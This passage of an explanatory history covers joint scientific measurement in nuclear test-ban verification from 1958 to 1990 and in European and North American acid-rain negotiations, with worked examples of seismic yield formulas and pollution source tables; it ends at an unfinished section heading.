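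The officials also considered a fallback of banning tests in the atmosphere and leaving underground tests for further study. One of their papers predicted that the Soviet Union might accept this if the only alternative was a complete breakdown. The Soviet Union accepted roughly this arrangement four and a half years later.

American negotiators gave Tsarapkin the new figures on 5 January 1959. They had expected the Soviets to be somewhat suspicious and then accept the data. Instead, the Soviet government refused for months to consider it, saying that the Americans had not used the type of seismometer the conference had specified.

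Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, raised a second problem. At the suggestion of Edward Teller, a physicist who opposed a test ban, they worked out how a country might hide an underground test by setting it off in a large cavity. Normally the blast crushes the surrounding rock and sends a strong seismic wave outward. In a large enough cavity, the pressure spreads over a wide area of wall and the rock springs back without breaking, so much less energy goes into seismic waves. Albert Latter and his colleagues calculated that this could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. At that limit, a 300 kt explosion would look like a 1 kt explosion.

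The effect was real, but Latter's figure was too high. In March 1959, a panel chaired by Lloyd Berkner estimated that a cavity would probably reduce the apparent yield about tenfold. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, puts the reduction at about 70 for low-frequency waves and 7 to 10 for high-frequency ones. It adds that nobody could secretly dig a cavity large and strong enough to muffle a 10 kt explosion. Neither side could have shown in 1959 how large the reduction was, because a proper trial needed a nuclear explosion in a large cavity and both had suspended testing.

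### The working group of late 1959

In November 1959 the Soviet Union finally agreed to send its seismologists to discuss the new data. The experts met in Geneva as Technical Working Group 2, but could not agree even on what their instruments had recorded. On 1 December, while they were still arguing, their governments signed the Antarctic Treaty, which gave each of them the right to inspect any station in Antarctica.

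Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* reconstructs the quarrel from the verbatim records. Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet delegation, treated the 1958 report as binding, while the Americans treated it as an estimate that they should revise. The Americans had recorded the explosions with the Benioff seismograph, which they considered the best available. Soviet experts replied that it distorted the signals and did not meet the 1958 specification. Fisk said that no existing instrument met it, including the Soviet ones. No scientist on either side argued against his own delegation's view of the Benioff.

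They also disagreed over which readings to count. A layer deep in the earth weakens the waves in a "shadow zone" between roughly 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres from an explosion. Soviet scientists left out readings from this zone, and the Americans insisted on using all of them. For Blanca, the largest underground explosion in the series, the Soviet average was magnitude 5.1 and the American average 4.8. Neither side had many explosions to work with. Barth counts five in the series that produced significant seismic waves, while Richards and Zavales think only two gave data good enough to evaluate the Geneva system.

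These choices led to two formulas for the magnitude M of an explosion with a yield of Y kilotons:

American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The logarithms are to base 10, so log Y is zero for a 1 kt explosion. The American formula gives it a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet formula 4.2. Because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, this gap led to very different estimates of how many earthquakes a year were larger than a 1 kt explosion. The Americans estimated 25,000 and the Soviet scientists 3,000. The 1958 conference had estimated 10,000.

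A formula published in 1981, when seismologists had data from many more explosions, gives a typical 1 kt underground test in Nevada a magnitude of 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the two delegations' answers. In eastern Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union later did most of its underground testing, the figure is about 4.45, a stronger signal than either delegation had assumed. The delegations had been arguing over measurements from Nevada rock, although the Americans mainly wanted to monitor the Soviet Union.

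Barth finds that every expert's position matched his nationality, but this does not show that the scientists were following orders. He finds no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. On the American side, Hans Bethe, a prominent supporter of a test ban, presented the cavity theory together with Latter, who opposed one. Bethe had no political reason to do this, so he presumably thought the theory was correct.

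The experts' more basic mistake in 1958 was to agree on conclusions drawn from a single explosion without agreeing on how to revise them when more data arrived. By the time it did, each side could see which method of analysis would help its government. The group could not write a joint statement. Its report had one annex of agreed technical improvements and three giving the separate views of the Soviet, American and British delegations.

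### The 1963 treaty leaves underground tests out

In February 1960 the United States proposed a ban on all tests except those in space and underground ones below seismic magnitude 4.75, which its experts took to mean a yield of about 20 kilotons. It also proposed that the three countries do joint research to lower this threshold. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold and the research in March, provided that all three also suspended smaller tests in the meantime.

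The number of inspections remained in dispute. The United States wanted about 20 a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union was willing to allow three. Better data narrowed this gap. In 1962 American researchers found that the Soviet Union had only about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, rather than the 100 estimated earlier. The United States lowered its demand to between eight and ten inspections, and Khrushchev offered two or three. More seismology would not have removed Khrushchev's suspicion that inspections were a cover for spying, or President Kennedy's need to persuade two-thirds of the Senate that a treaty was safe.

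The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both governments more eager to reach an agreement. In July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests, and negotiators in Moscow finished the text in ten days. Frank Press, the only seismologist in the American delegation, tried to meet his Soviet counterparts, but his hosts said they were all away or unavailable.

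The Limited Test Ban Treaty took effect in October 1963. It prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It has no provisions for verification because each country could monitor the others from outside their borders. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development. Over the next three decades, countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

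Seismologists solved most of the identification problem soon afterwards. They found that explosions produce much weaker surface waves, which travel along the ground, than earthquakes with equally strong P-waves. An American explosion under the Aleutian Islands had a surface-wave magnitude of 3.9. A comparable earthquake would have had one of about 6.1, with surface waves some 160 times larger. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring was as good as the United States had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network. With that network, it would have been about ten times better.

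Despite this progress, the governments returned to talks on a full ban only briefly in the late 1970s and then not until 1994, which suggests that poor monitoring was not the main obstacle. In the United States, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had supported the 1963 treaty on condition that an extensive underground testing programme continued, so detection was probably never the deciding issue for them or for much of the weapons establishment.

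### The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. The US Senate did not approve it, but both governments said they would respect the limit. In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation". The evidence came mostly from seismic records, so the charge depended on how analysts converted seismic magnitude into explosive yield.

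American seismologists had worked out the conversion mainly from tests in Nevada. The rock deep beneath the Nevada site is hot and perhaps partly molten, and it absorbs much of the energy in a P-wave. The rock beneath the Soviet site in eastern Kazakhstan is old, cold and solid, and transmits the wave well. An explosion there produces a larger magnitude than an identical one in Nevada. Richards and Zavales give a formula for each site:

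Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Eastern Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Suppose the Soviet Union explodes a 150 kt device, the largest the treaty allows. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so the magnitude is 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176, or 6.08. An analyst who puts 6.08 into the Nevada formula gets (6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81, or 2.67, as the logarithm of the yield. That is about 465 kt, so a legal test appears to be about three times the limit.

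| True yield in Kazakhstan | Magnitude | Yield from the Nevada formula |
|---|---|---|
| 44 kt | 5.68 | about 150 kt |
| 100 kt | 5.95 | about 320 kt |
| 150 kt | 6.08 | about 465 kt |

By the 1980s American analysts were correcting for the difference, and the argument was over how much to correct. In this example the right correction is to subtract 0.4 of a magnitude unit. An analyst who subtracts only 0.2 still gets about 260 kt and concludes that the Soviet Union cheated.

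Even with the right correction, seismic estimates of yield vary. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that the government described its estimates as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that the true yield lies between half and twice the estimate in 95 cases out of 100. If a country tests repeatedly at exactly 150 kt, about half of the estimates will be above 150 kt. Of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974, about ten had central estimates above the limit. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed the limit.

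Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was among the first to study the whole distribution of Soviet yields, and found it consistent with compliance. This finding is fairly strong evidence because Livermore designed nuclear weapons and had no obvious interest in making test limits look easy to verify. Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, argued in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* in January 1987 that analysts had generally overestimated Soviet yields and that the Soviet Union was observing the limits. He also sat on the advisory panel for the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so his paper and that study are not entirely independent.

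The best way to find the right correction was to measure an explosion of known yield at the Soviet site. The treaty required each side to hand over geological data and the yields of two past explosions from each testing area, but only after ratification. The Senate had held back partly because it doubted that anyone could verify the treaty, so it was waiting for evidence it would get only by approving the treaty. Even then, it would have had to trust the Soviet figures.

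### The stations of 1986

A private American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, acted first. In May 1986 it agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations near both countries' main test sites, and by July American scientists had instruments running in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985 and was urging the United States to do the same, so it had a political reason to show it would accept monitoring.

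Soviet scientists calibrated the test site by setting off chemical explosions of known size nearby. One explosion was equivalent to ten tons of TNT, less than a thousandth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A station 255 kilometres away recorded it clearly, even though waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand arrived at about the same time.

The stations did not settle the dispute over the 150 kt limit. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it required the Americans to switch off their instruments during its nuclear tests. But the project showed that the Soviet government would let foreigners operate seismometers near its most sensitive sites, which it had resisted for much of the period before 1963.

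### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration wanted a different kind of measurement, called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole beside the one that holds the nuclear device and lower an electrical cable into it. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface record how fast the working part shortens. The engineers calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock. They call such methods hydrodynamic because rock behaves like a fluid under the pressure of the shock wave.

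According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the administration said CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kt. CORRTEX requires foreign staff at the test site and advance notice of every explosion, and it cannot detect a secret test elsewhere. The Office thought seismic methods could be about as accurate once the Soviet site had been calibrated, and suggested using CORRTEX to check the yields of the calibration explosions. In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try CORRTEX on one or two explosions at the Soviet site.

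In the Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. At each site, the hosts and the visitors both measured the explosion with their own hydrodynamic equipment. Seismologists in both countries recorded the waves, and each government gave the other data on five earlier tests. As A and B needed to do in the worked example, the two countries tried the disputed method on a case where they had another way to learn the answer.

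The governments kept the official yields confidential, but press reports put the on-site measurements of the Soviet explosion at between 115 and 122 kt. *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) gives 113 kt, calculated from body waves and surface waves. *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990) gives 118 kt, based on four stations within 750 kilometres. The 1990 paper uses a formula from Nevada for a wave that travels through the earth's crust and largely avoids the hot rock below, so the formula can work in Kazakhstan when the one for P-waves does not.

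### Did the experiment settle the science?

The joint experiment confirmed what most seismologists already believed. Sykes had published his view 20 months before the Soviet explosion, and the Office of Technology Assessment had reached much the same conclusion four months before the explosion. Sykes and Ekstrom used calibration curves that seismologists had derived earlier, so this was close to a fair test of a prediction. The uncorrected Nevada formula would have given about 365 kt for a 115 kt explosion, so the result was strong evidence for a large correction.

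One explosion could not show how accurate the method was in general. Each technique had an uncertainty of 30% or more, so the agreement of the estimates to within about 8% must have been partly luck. The experiment also could not prove that every earlier Soviet test had been legal. Its main scientific value was that American officials no longer had to rely on Soviet figures for the yield of a Soviet test.

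The politics were also changing. Mikhail Gorbachev was willing to accept intrusive inspection, and in December 1987 he and Reagan had signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles that allowed each country to inspect the other's missile bases. On testing, both governments had agreed to start with verification of the existing treaties and leave deeper limits for later, which suited the Reagan administration because it wanted to keep testing.

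In June 1990 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed a new protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. It lets each side make hydrodynamic measurements at the other's site for any test with a planned yield above 50 kt, and send inspectors for any above 35 kt. It also provides for seismic measurements from stations inside the testing country. The US Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to 0 in September, and it came into force on 11 December 1990.

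The protocol kept the on-site method that the administration had been asking for since 1986. It would have relied on calibrated seismic stations if the experiment had simply converted the administration to seismology. The experiment probably helped most by showing that the two militaries could take such measurements on each other's ground without revealing weapons secrets. The protection mattered less by the time the treaty was in force, because the Soviet Union had already carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990.

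### The Group of Scientific Experts

A quieter joint investigation had been running since 1976, when the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts at Sweden's suggestion. Its members designed a global system for exchanging seismic data. Under their mandate, they were not to judge whether the system would be good enough to verify a test ban, so they avoided the question that the experts of 1959 had failed to settle. They tested their designs with real stations and data centres in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995. The last trial network became the basis for monitoring the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the United Nations adopted in September 1996. The treaty provides for 170 seismic stations, about as many as Penney's plan. Fifty of them send data continuously, and Richards and Zavales expect these alone to detect events down to about magnitude 3.25 in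 Eurasia and North America. Because of two decades of shared practice, negotiators had a working system to adopt once they wanted a treaty. The treaty is still not in force because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

### The five questions

1. **What did the parties dispute?** In 1958 they disputed whether seismometers could identify secret underground tests well enough to police a ban. In the 1980s they disputed whether Soviet tests had exceeded 150 kt, which depended on how to correct for the rock in Kazakhstan.
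2. **Who measured, and who held the evidence?** The experts of 1958 and 1959 relied almost entirely on American explosions and American records. In 1988 each country measured both explosions with its own equipment.
3. **What did they find?** The 1958 conference found that about 170 posts could police a ban down to roughly 5 kt. American experts soon thought this too optimistic, though it later turned out to be too cautious. The 1988 measurements supported the seismologists who had said that the uncorrected Nevada formula greatly overstated Soviet yields.
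4. **Did any party change its position?** In 1959 no delegation did, although better earthquake data later led the United States to ask for fewer inspections. After 1988 the Senate approved a treaty it had left unratified since the 1970s, but the administration still insisted on measuring at the test site.
5. **How long did it take to reach a binding decision?** The Limited Test Ban Treaty came into force just over five years after the Conference of Experts opened, and it left out the tests that the experts had found hardest to monitor. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty came into force 27 months after the Soviet explosion of 1988, and more than 16 years after the two countries had signed it.

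## Acid rain in Europe and North America

Burning coal and oil releases sulphur dioxide. Some of this gas becomes sulphuric acid in the air and falls in rain and snow, often hundreds of kilometres away. In the late 1960s Swedish and Norwegian scientists began to argue that this acid was killing the fish in their lakes, and that much of the sulphur came from Britain and central Europe. In the 1970s Canada made a similar complaint about the United States. Nitrogen oxides from engines and power stations add to the acid, but the early arguments were mostly about sulphur.

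Governments in both regions began by studying the problem together, and took more than ten years from the first joint study to reach a binding agreement on emissions cuts. Critics were partly right when they said that the countries that would have to pay for the cuts were using research to delay them.

### Measuring sulphur across borders

At the United Nations environment conference in Stockholm in 1972, the Scandinavian delegations tried to interest other countries in acid rain and got little support. The same year the OECD, an organisation of mostly Western industrial countries, started a programme in which eleven European countries measured sulphur in air and rain and estimated where it came from. By 1977 the programme had shown that emissions in one European country measurably affected the air and rain in others. But a lot of sulphur crossed the Iron Curtain, and the OECD had no members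 in the Soviet bloc.

Both blocs belonged to the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which set up a larger monitoring network, EMEP, in 1977. Sliggers and Kakebeeke (2004) tell its history in *Clearing the Air* through officials and scientists who took part and who admit they may not be impartial. A Norwegian laboratory coordinated the measurements. The national laboratories ran comparison exercises, which made it easier to tell real differences in the rain from differences in method. Centres in Oslo and Moscow modelled how the wind carried the sulphur.

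The modellers needed to know how much sulphur each country emitted in each square of a map. The Soviet Union refused to provide these figures because they would have revealed where its industry was. Instead, the Moscow centre ran its own model and reported how much sulphur crossed the Soviet Union's western border, for each 150-kilometre stretch and each six-hour period. The other countries had to accept this calculation without seeing its inputs, although stations on their own side of the border gave them a partial check. Western secrecy also caused difficulties for the Soviet Union, as American export rules held up the Moscow centre's purchase of a portable computer until diplomats negotiated a way round them.

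### How to build and read a blame table

EMEP's most influential product was a table showing how much of each country's sulphur landed in every other country. Scientists call it a source-receptor matrix, and it soon acquired the nickname "blame matrix". Measurements alone cannot produce one, because a rain gauge in Norway collects sulphur from everywhere at once. The modellers build the table in steps:

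1. They place each country's reported emissions on the map.
2. They use a year of weather records to calculate where the wind carries the sulphur, how fast it turns into acid and where it comes down.
3. They compare the results with what the monitoring stations measured.
4. They repeat the calculation with one country's emissions reduced, and attribute the difference to that country.
5. They add up the squares inside each receiving country, and move on to the next source.

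The Norwegian centre now does 250 such runs a year to cover five pollutants and about 50 countries or regions (MET Norway, 2019). The figures below, in thousands of tonnes of sulphur, come from the table for 2000 in Sliggers and Kakebeeke.

| Source | Landed in Norway | Landed in Sweden | Landed in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 3.7 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Sweden | 1.2 | 11.2 | 0.1 |
| Britain | 13.3 | 10.7 | 131.0 |
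| Germany | 6.4 | 13.0 | 2.0 |
| Poland | 6.2 | 27.6 | 1.0 |
| All other sources | 43.5 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Total | 74.3 | 157.0 | 191.7 |

The columns show where the sulphur that fell on each country came from, and the rows show where each country's emissions went. Norway produced only 5% of the sulphur that fell on it, while Britain produced 18% of it. Norway sent Britain too little to register. Norway emitted 13,100 tonnes that year, slightly less than the amount of British sulphur that fell on Norway.

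If deposition falls in proportion to emissions, closing all of Norway's factories and power stations would have reduced the country's sulphur deposition by only 5%. A 30% cut in British emissions would have reduced Norway's deposition by slightly more. Norway therefore couldn't protect its lakes by itself, and it had almost nothing to offer Britain in return for a cut. The same cut would have kept about ten times as much sulphur out of Britain as out of Norway, but British ministers heard few complaints about British lakes.

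Many governments had reservations about the method in the early years and accepted it only after long discussions. The table is also limited in scope, since it shows where the sulphur landed but not whether it did any harm there or what anyone should do about it.

### A convention without cuts

In 1978 Norway and the Soviet Union agreed to press for a convention on acid rain. Norway wanted cuts in emissions. The Soviet Union wanted a high-level East–West meeting on the environment, which Western governments had been resisting as propaganda, and ministers could sign a convention there.

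Valentin Sokolovsky, a Soviet official who took part, describes the argument in Sliggers and Kakebeeke. The British delegation doubted that acid rain crossed borders. Norway and Sweden replied that several times more sulphur fell on them than they emitted. At the end of 1978 EMEP's first results supported them, and in Sokolovsky's view the British could no longer defend their position. West Germany and France then argued that few countries cared about acid rain, so it was not urgent for Europe as a whole. Sokolovsky was not a neutral observer, but it is believable that governments unwilling to pay raised a new objection after shared measurements had removed the first.

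Thirty-four governments and the European Economic Community signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution in November 1979. It committed them to research, monitoring and the exchange of information, and made EMEP permanent. They promised only to "endeavour to limit" pollution and to reduce it gradually as far as possible. Article 6 calls for the best available technology "which is economically feasible" (FCDO, 1983). The Nordic countries had proposed actual cuts but could not even get a clause providing for later protocols. Lars Björkbom, a Swedish negotiator, recalls that most governments on both sides of the Iron Curtain made sure the obligations would be undemanding.

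### The 30% protocol

The convention came into force in March 1983. That June, Norway, Sweden and Finland proposed that every party cut its sulphur emissions by 30% from their 1980 level by 1993. The proposal might have failed if West Germany had not already switched from opposing emission cuts to supporting them.

The change began in 1982 with reports that German forests were dying. The press called it *Waldsterben*, or forest death. Dieter Jost, a German official, writes in Sliggers and Kakebeeke that magazine articles did more to alarm the public than the many scientific papers behind them. German companies could also offer a remedy, flue-gas desulphurisation, which washes 80 to 95% of the sulphur dioxide out of a power station's smoke. At a conference in Munich in June 1984, delegates worked out in an afternoon and an evening that fitting this equipment to every power station would cut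 emissions by about 30% in most countries. The 30% target was therefore based on what was technically feasible, without any calculation of how far emissions had to fall to protect the lakes.

The Soviet Union supported the 30% target too, provided that countries could cut the sulphur crossing their borders instead of their total emissions. Sokolovsky explains that his government was already replacing coal and oil with natural gas, and expected to cut emissions in the European part of the country by at least 43% anyway. Björkbom suspects that the government also hoped to divide NATO, whose members were quarrelling over new American missiles in West Germany. Both could be true, since supporting the target might divide NATO without requiring cuts beyond those the Soviet Union already expected to make.

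About twenty countries signed the protocol in Helsinki in July 1985, and it took effect in September 1987. Britain, the United States and Poland stayed out. The British and American governments had objected that the 30% target had no scientific justification, and Björkbom concedes that they were right. All the parties met the target, and together they cut their emissions by more than half. It is hard to say how much the protocol contributed, because some countries that had not signed did about as well, industry in eastern Europe collapsed after 1989, and several western countries had chosen nuclear power or gas long before.

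Germany's forests did not die on the scale that magazines had predicted, and scientists came to think that the damage had several causes, including drought. Stronger evidence about Scandinavian lakes had not persuaded West Germany, but the country changed its position over the forests because its voters could see the trees.

### The Surface Waters Acidification Programme

Britain emitted more sulphur dioxide than any other country in western Europe. More than half came from power stations owned by the Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB), the state company that supplied England and Wales. In March 1983 the board's chairman, Walter Marshall, asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, to supervise a five-year study of acid lakes. Sir John Mason, then the society's treasurer, explains in *The rationale, design and management of the Surface Waters Acidification Programme*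 (1991) that the CEGB already had good scientists working on the subject, but Marshall realised that its critics would distrust whatever they found.

The Royal Society ran the programme with the Norwegian and Swedish academies. The CEGB and the National Coal Board paid £5 million for it, but were to have no influence over the work once the parties had agreed on its aims and size. The programme began in September 1983. That November, when an MP asked in Parliament what the CEGB was doing to monitor the effects of its emissions, a minister cited the programme in reply (Hansard, 1983).

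The academies agreed on four questions:

1. Apart from acidity, what determines whether a lake has fish?
2. What features of the surrounding land make the water fit or unfit for them?
3. How far is acid deposition changing those features?
4. What would a given cut in man-made sulphur do for the water and the fish?

Only the fourth was close to the decision that ministers faced. The programme did not plan to study forests, although damage to them had just changed West German policy. The CEGB offered to pay for that research too if the academies saw a good reason for it.

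### Did the programme buy time?

The timing of the British study looked bad. Norwegian scientists had already carried out a national study, from 1972 to 1980, of what acid rain did to fish and forests. The British study began three months after the Nordic countries proposed the 30% cut and was due to finish around the end of the 1980s.

*Presentation on Acid Deposition* (Nicholson, 1984) shows what the British government believed at the time. Robin Nicholson, the Cabinet Office's chief scientific adviser, wrote it to prepare Margaret Thatcher for about an hour and a half of scientific talks and discussion at Chequers, her country residence. He expected ministers to leave with the impression that lake acidification was "fairly well understood", and that the long-term solution was to cut emissions from power stations and vehicles. He thought forest damage was poorly understood and might lead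 to expensive panic measures. He also told Thatcher that she would not need to decide anything that day. One slide for the meeting, titled "A little bit of sulphur does you good!", showed low levels of sulphur dioxide increasing crop yields.

If Nicholson was right, ministers did not need five more years of research to learn whether sulphur harmed lakes, and were more worried about the cost of cutting emissions. According to the slides, a 30% cut by 1995 would cost £600 million in new equipment and £140 million a year. A year's delay would therefore have saved 28 times the cost of the whole research programme. The sponsors could gain from a delay whatever the scientists found, though this doesn't prove that Marshall wanted one.

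The best reply to the charge is the quality of the work. One team studied the history of the lakes. According to *Royal Society Water Acidification Project (SWAP) Palaeolimnology Programme*, the managers wanted the team to test rival explanations as well as trace when each lake had turned acid. Some scientists had suggested that new conifer plantations or changes in farming were to blame, while others thought the lakes had been growing more acid naturally for thousands of years.

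The team used diatoms, single-celled algae whose hard shells sink to the bottom and survive in the mud. Each species prefers water of a certain acidity, so the scientists could take a core of mud, date its layers, and work out from the shells in each one how acid the lake had been at the time. In places with heavily polluted rain, the lakes had turned acid quickly after about 1850, at roughly the time that industrial metals and soot from burning coal and oil appeared in the mud. Lakes on open moorland had turned acid too, so plantations could not be the main cause. Similar lakes in cleaner regions had changed little.

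Other researchers found that acid water dissolves aluminium from the soil, and that the aluminium damages the gills of fish. Calcium in the water gives some protection, so a lake on limestone can keep its fish while one on granite loses them. The programme presented its conclusions in London in March 1990. It found that acid deposition was the main cause of the damage and that cutting sulphur would help, although the soils would recover slowly. These findings went against the sponsors, who had paid for the study. Hansard's *Surface Water Acidification* records the government's response that the results had "cast valuable light on this subject".

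### Why Britain moved in 1986

Britain had made its first concession long before then. In September 1986, just before Thatcher visited Norway, the government announced that the CEGB would fit desulphurisation equipment to three large power stations for about £600 million. The government had earlier refused to join the countries committed to a 30% cut, which a House of Commons committee with a Conservative majority had recommended in September 1984.

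It presented this as a response to new scientific evidence, and some did exist. Work on lake mud in Galloway, in south-west Scotland, published in 1985, counted strongly against the explanation based on plantations. But the joint programme did not hold its mid-term conference until 1987, so its final results cannot have influenced the decision. Marshall and his scientists may still have learned something from its early findings and from working with Norwegians who knew the lakes well.

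Other pressures were at least as strong. Thatcher was about to face protesters in Oslo, and the European Community was negotiating a directive that would force large power stations to cut their emissions. Björkbom thinks British resistance disappeared because the government had defeated the coal miners' union and could start to break up the state energy industry. His account explains Britain's later willingness to make deep cuts better than the timing in 1986. After privatization, companies built gas-fired stations, which emit almost no sulphur, so the cuts became much cheaper.

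Research probably made it easier for the CEGB to give way without embarrassment, but politics determined the timing. A European directive set the first binding limits on British power stations in November 1988, sixteen months before the programme reported.

### Cuts based on what ecosystems tolerate

Under the flat 30% cut, a tonne of sulphur that fell on the Atlantic counted the same as a tonne that fell on a Norwegian lake. For the next protocol, negotiators wanted to make cuts where they would do the most good. They began with the critical load, which Sliggers and Kakebeeke define as the highest yearly deposition that is unlikely to harm an ecosystem in the long term. Each country mapped its own critical loads by an agreed method.

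The calculation came mainly from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA). The United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries had founded this institute near Vienna in 1972 so that scientists from both blocs could work together. Its computer model, RAINS, combined the critical loads and EMEP's blame table with estimates of what each country would pay for each further cut. It then looked for the cheapest set of national cuts that met this condition in every square of the map:

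sum over all countries of (emissions × share that lands in the square) + background ≤ target for the square

An example shows why this saves money. Suppose two countries each emit 100 tonnes of sulphur, and cutting a tonne costs the same in both. A lake receives 20% of the first country's sulphur and 5% of the second's, or 25 tonnes in all. To reduce this to 19 tonnes with equal cuts, each country must cut 24%, or 48 tonnes in total. If only the first country cuts, 30 tonnes is enough. Equal cuts therefore cost 60% more, though they look fairer, at least to the first country.

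Choosing the targets was harder than running the model. Even with the best technology everywhere, some places would still receive more than their critical load. Negotiators first let each government set its own target, but they gave up on this approach in 1992 because a strict target would force neighbouring countries to make expensive cuts, and there were no agreed rules for choosing. The Norwegian delegation proposed reducing the gap between deposition and critical load by the same percentage in every grid square, and the final scenario set that percentage at 60%. For example, if a square received 20 kilograms per hectare and could tolerate 5, the gap of 15 had to shrink by 9, which gave a target of 11.

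The choice of 60% was political, since science could not determine a correct figure, and the governments used the model to see what it would cost. They signed the protocol in Oslo in 1994 with a different limit for each country. Britain signed this time, and agreed to cut its emissions by 80% from their 1980 level by 2010. Sliggers and Kakebeeke report an estimate that the approach saved several billion euros a year compared with equal cuts giving the same protection.

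Trust in the calculation took years to build. The negotiators used three models, including one from Imperial College London, and the modellers found that the results differed mainly because the inputs did. Governments supplied the emissions data and critical loads, so they had less reason to dismiss the results as foreign. The book also mentions two weaknesses: few people outside the process understand RAINS in detail, and a group that works by consensus may seldom hear from anyone who disagrees.

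### The United States and Canada

In August 1980 the United States and Canada signed a memorandum of intent on air pollution crossing their border. They promised to prepare an agreement and to enforce their existing laws in the meantime. An annex, which the Marine Mammal Commission reprints, set up joint expert groups to support the negotiations, including one on damage and one on how pollution travels. Multinational Monitor (1980) complained within weeks that the memorandum did nothing to reduce the acid rain already falling and only laid the groundwork for talks.

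Ronald Reagan became president five months later and had little enthusiasm for new pollution controls. In February 1982, according to *Acid rain clouds US and Canadian relations*, Canada proposed that both countries halve their sulphur dioxide emissions by 1990, which would keep the sulphate falling in rain below 20 kilograms per hectare a year. The United States rejected the proposal in June as premature.

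The experts published their reports in February 1983. They agreed on much, including that sulphur crossed the border and that acid deposition was damaging sensitive lakes, but they disagreed about the target. The Canadian members recommended 20 kilograms, which they thought would protect all but the most sensitive waters. The American members said the evidence did not yet justify any particular number.

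The disagreement was only partly about science. Any such limit depends on how many lakes people are willing to lose, and the experts had no authority to decide that for their governments. Canada had also put forward the same number as its negotiating position a year earlier, so Americans had some reason to see it as a bid. In Europe, governments later chose the level of protection themselves and asked the modellers how to reach it, which kept the political choice separate from the science.

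The White House asked a panel of scientists led by the physicist William Nierenberg to review the evidence. In June 1983 the panel advised starting to cut emissions, even though nobody could yet say exactly what the cuts would achieve, but the administration preferred more research. That autumn the United States and Canada ran a joint experiment under an agreement that the US Department of Energy has published. They released a tracer gas at several places in both countries, including Dayton, Ohio, to test their models of how pollution travels.

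In March 1984 Canada invited European ministers to Ottawa to form a group of countries committed to the 30% cut, partly in the hope that the United States would join, which it did not. Between 1985 and 1987 the Canadian government and the provinces agreed to halve emissions in eastern Canada by 1994. The cuts helped some Canadian lakes and made it harder to accuse Canada of asking Americans to do what it would not do itself.

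### Ten years and half a billion dollars

Congress had also set up its own research programme in 1980, the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP), to study the causes and effects of acid rain for ten years and recommend what to do. It cost about $500 million, compared with about £5 million for the British boards' programme.

Congress created NAPAP in 1980 to help it choose a policy on acid rain. The programme's first assessment was due in 1985. In 1987 GAO, the office that audits the government for Congress, found that the assessment had been delayed until June 1987 because a new director of research was revising it extensively. The programme's annual reports were also late and contained no policy recommendations. Officials said the science was still too uncertain to support any.

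The interim assessment came out in September 1987. Many scientists and the Canadian government protested that its summary played down the damage, and the director, J. Laurence Kulp, soon left. Kulp argued in *Acid Rain* that the effects were smaller than people had feared in 1980, and he was partly right. Reason's *No Pap* (1990) summarises the later findings, which did not fully support either side. Pollution from burning fuel had caused most of the acidification in eastern lakes and streams, which industry had denied. But only 4% of the sampled lakes were acidic, and there was no sign of harm to crops.

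By the time that article appeared, in June 1990, both houses of Congress had passed their versions of a new Clean Air Act. President George H. W. Bush had sent them his bill in July 1989, and he signed the law in November 1990. It required annual sulphur dioxide emissions to fall by 10 million tons from their 1980 level and capped total emissions from large power stations. Companies that cut more than they had to could sell their spare permits. NAPAP published its full integrated assessment in 1991, too late to influence the law. In March of that year the United States and Canada signed an agreement that committed both to cuts they had mostly already adopted.

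The obstacles that fell in 1989 were political. Bush, unlike Reagan, had campaigned on the environment. George Mitchell of Maine, which had acid lakes, replaced Robert Byrd of coal-mining West Virginia as Senate majority leader. Emissions trading was also expected to make the cuts cheaper.

### Research as delay

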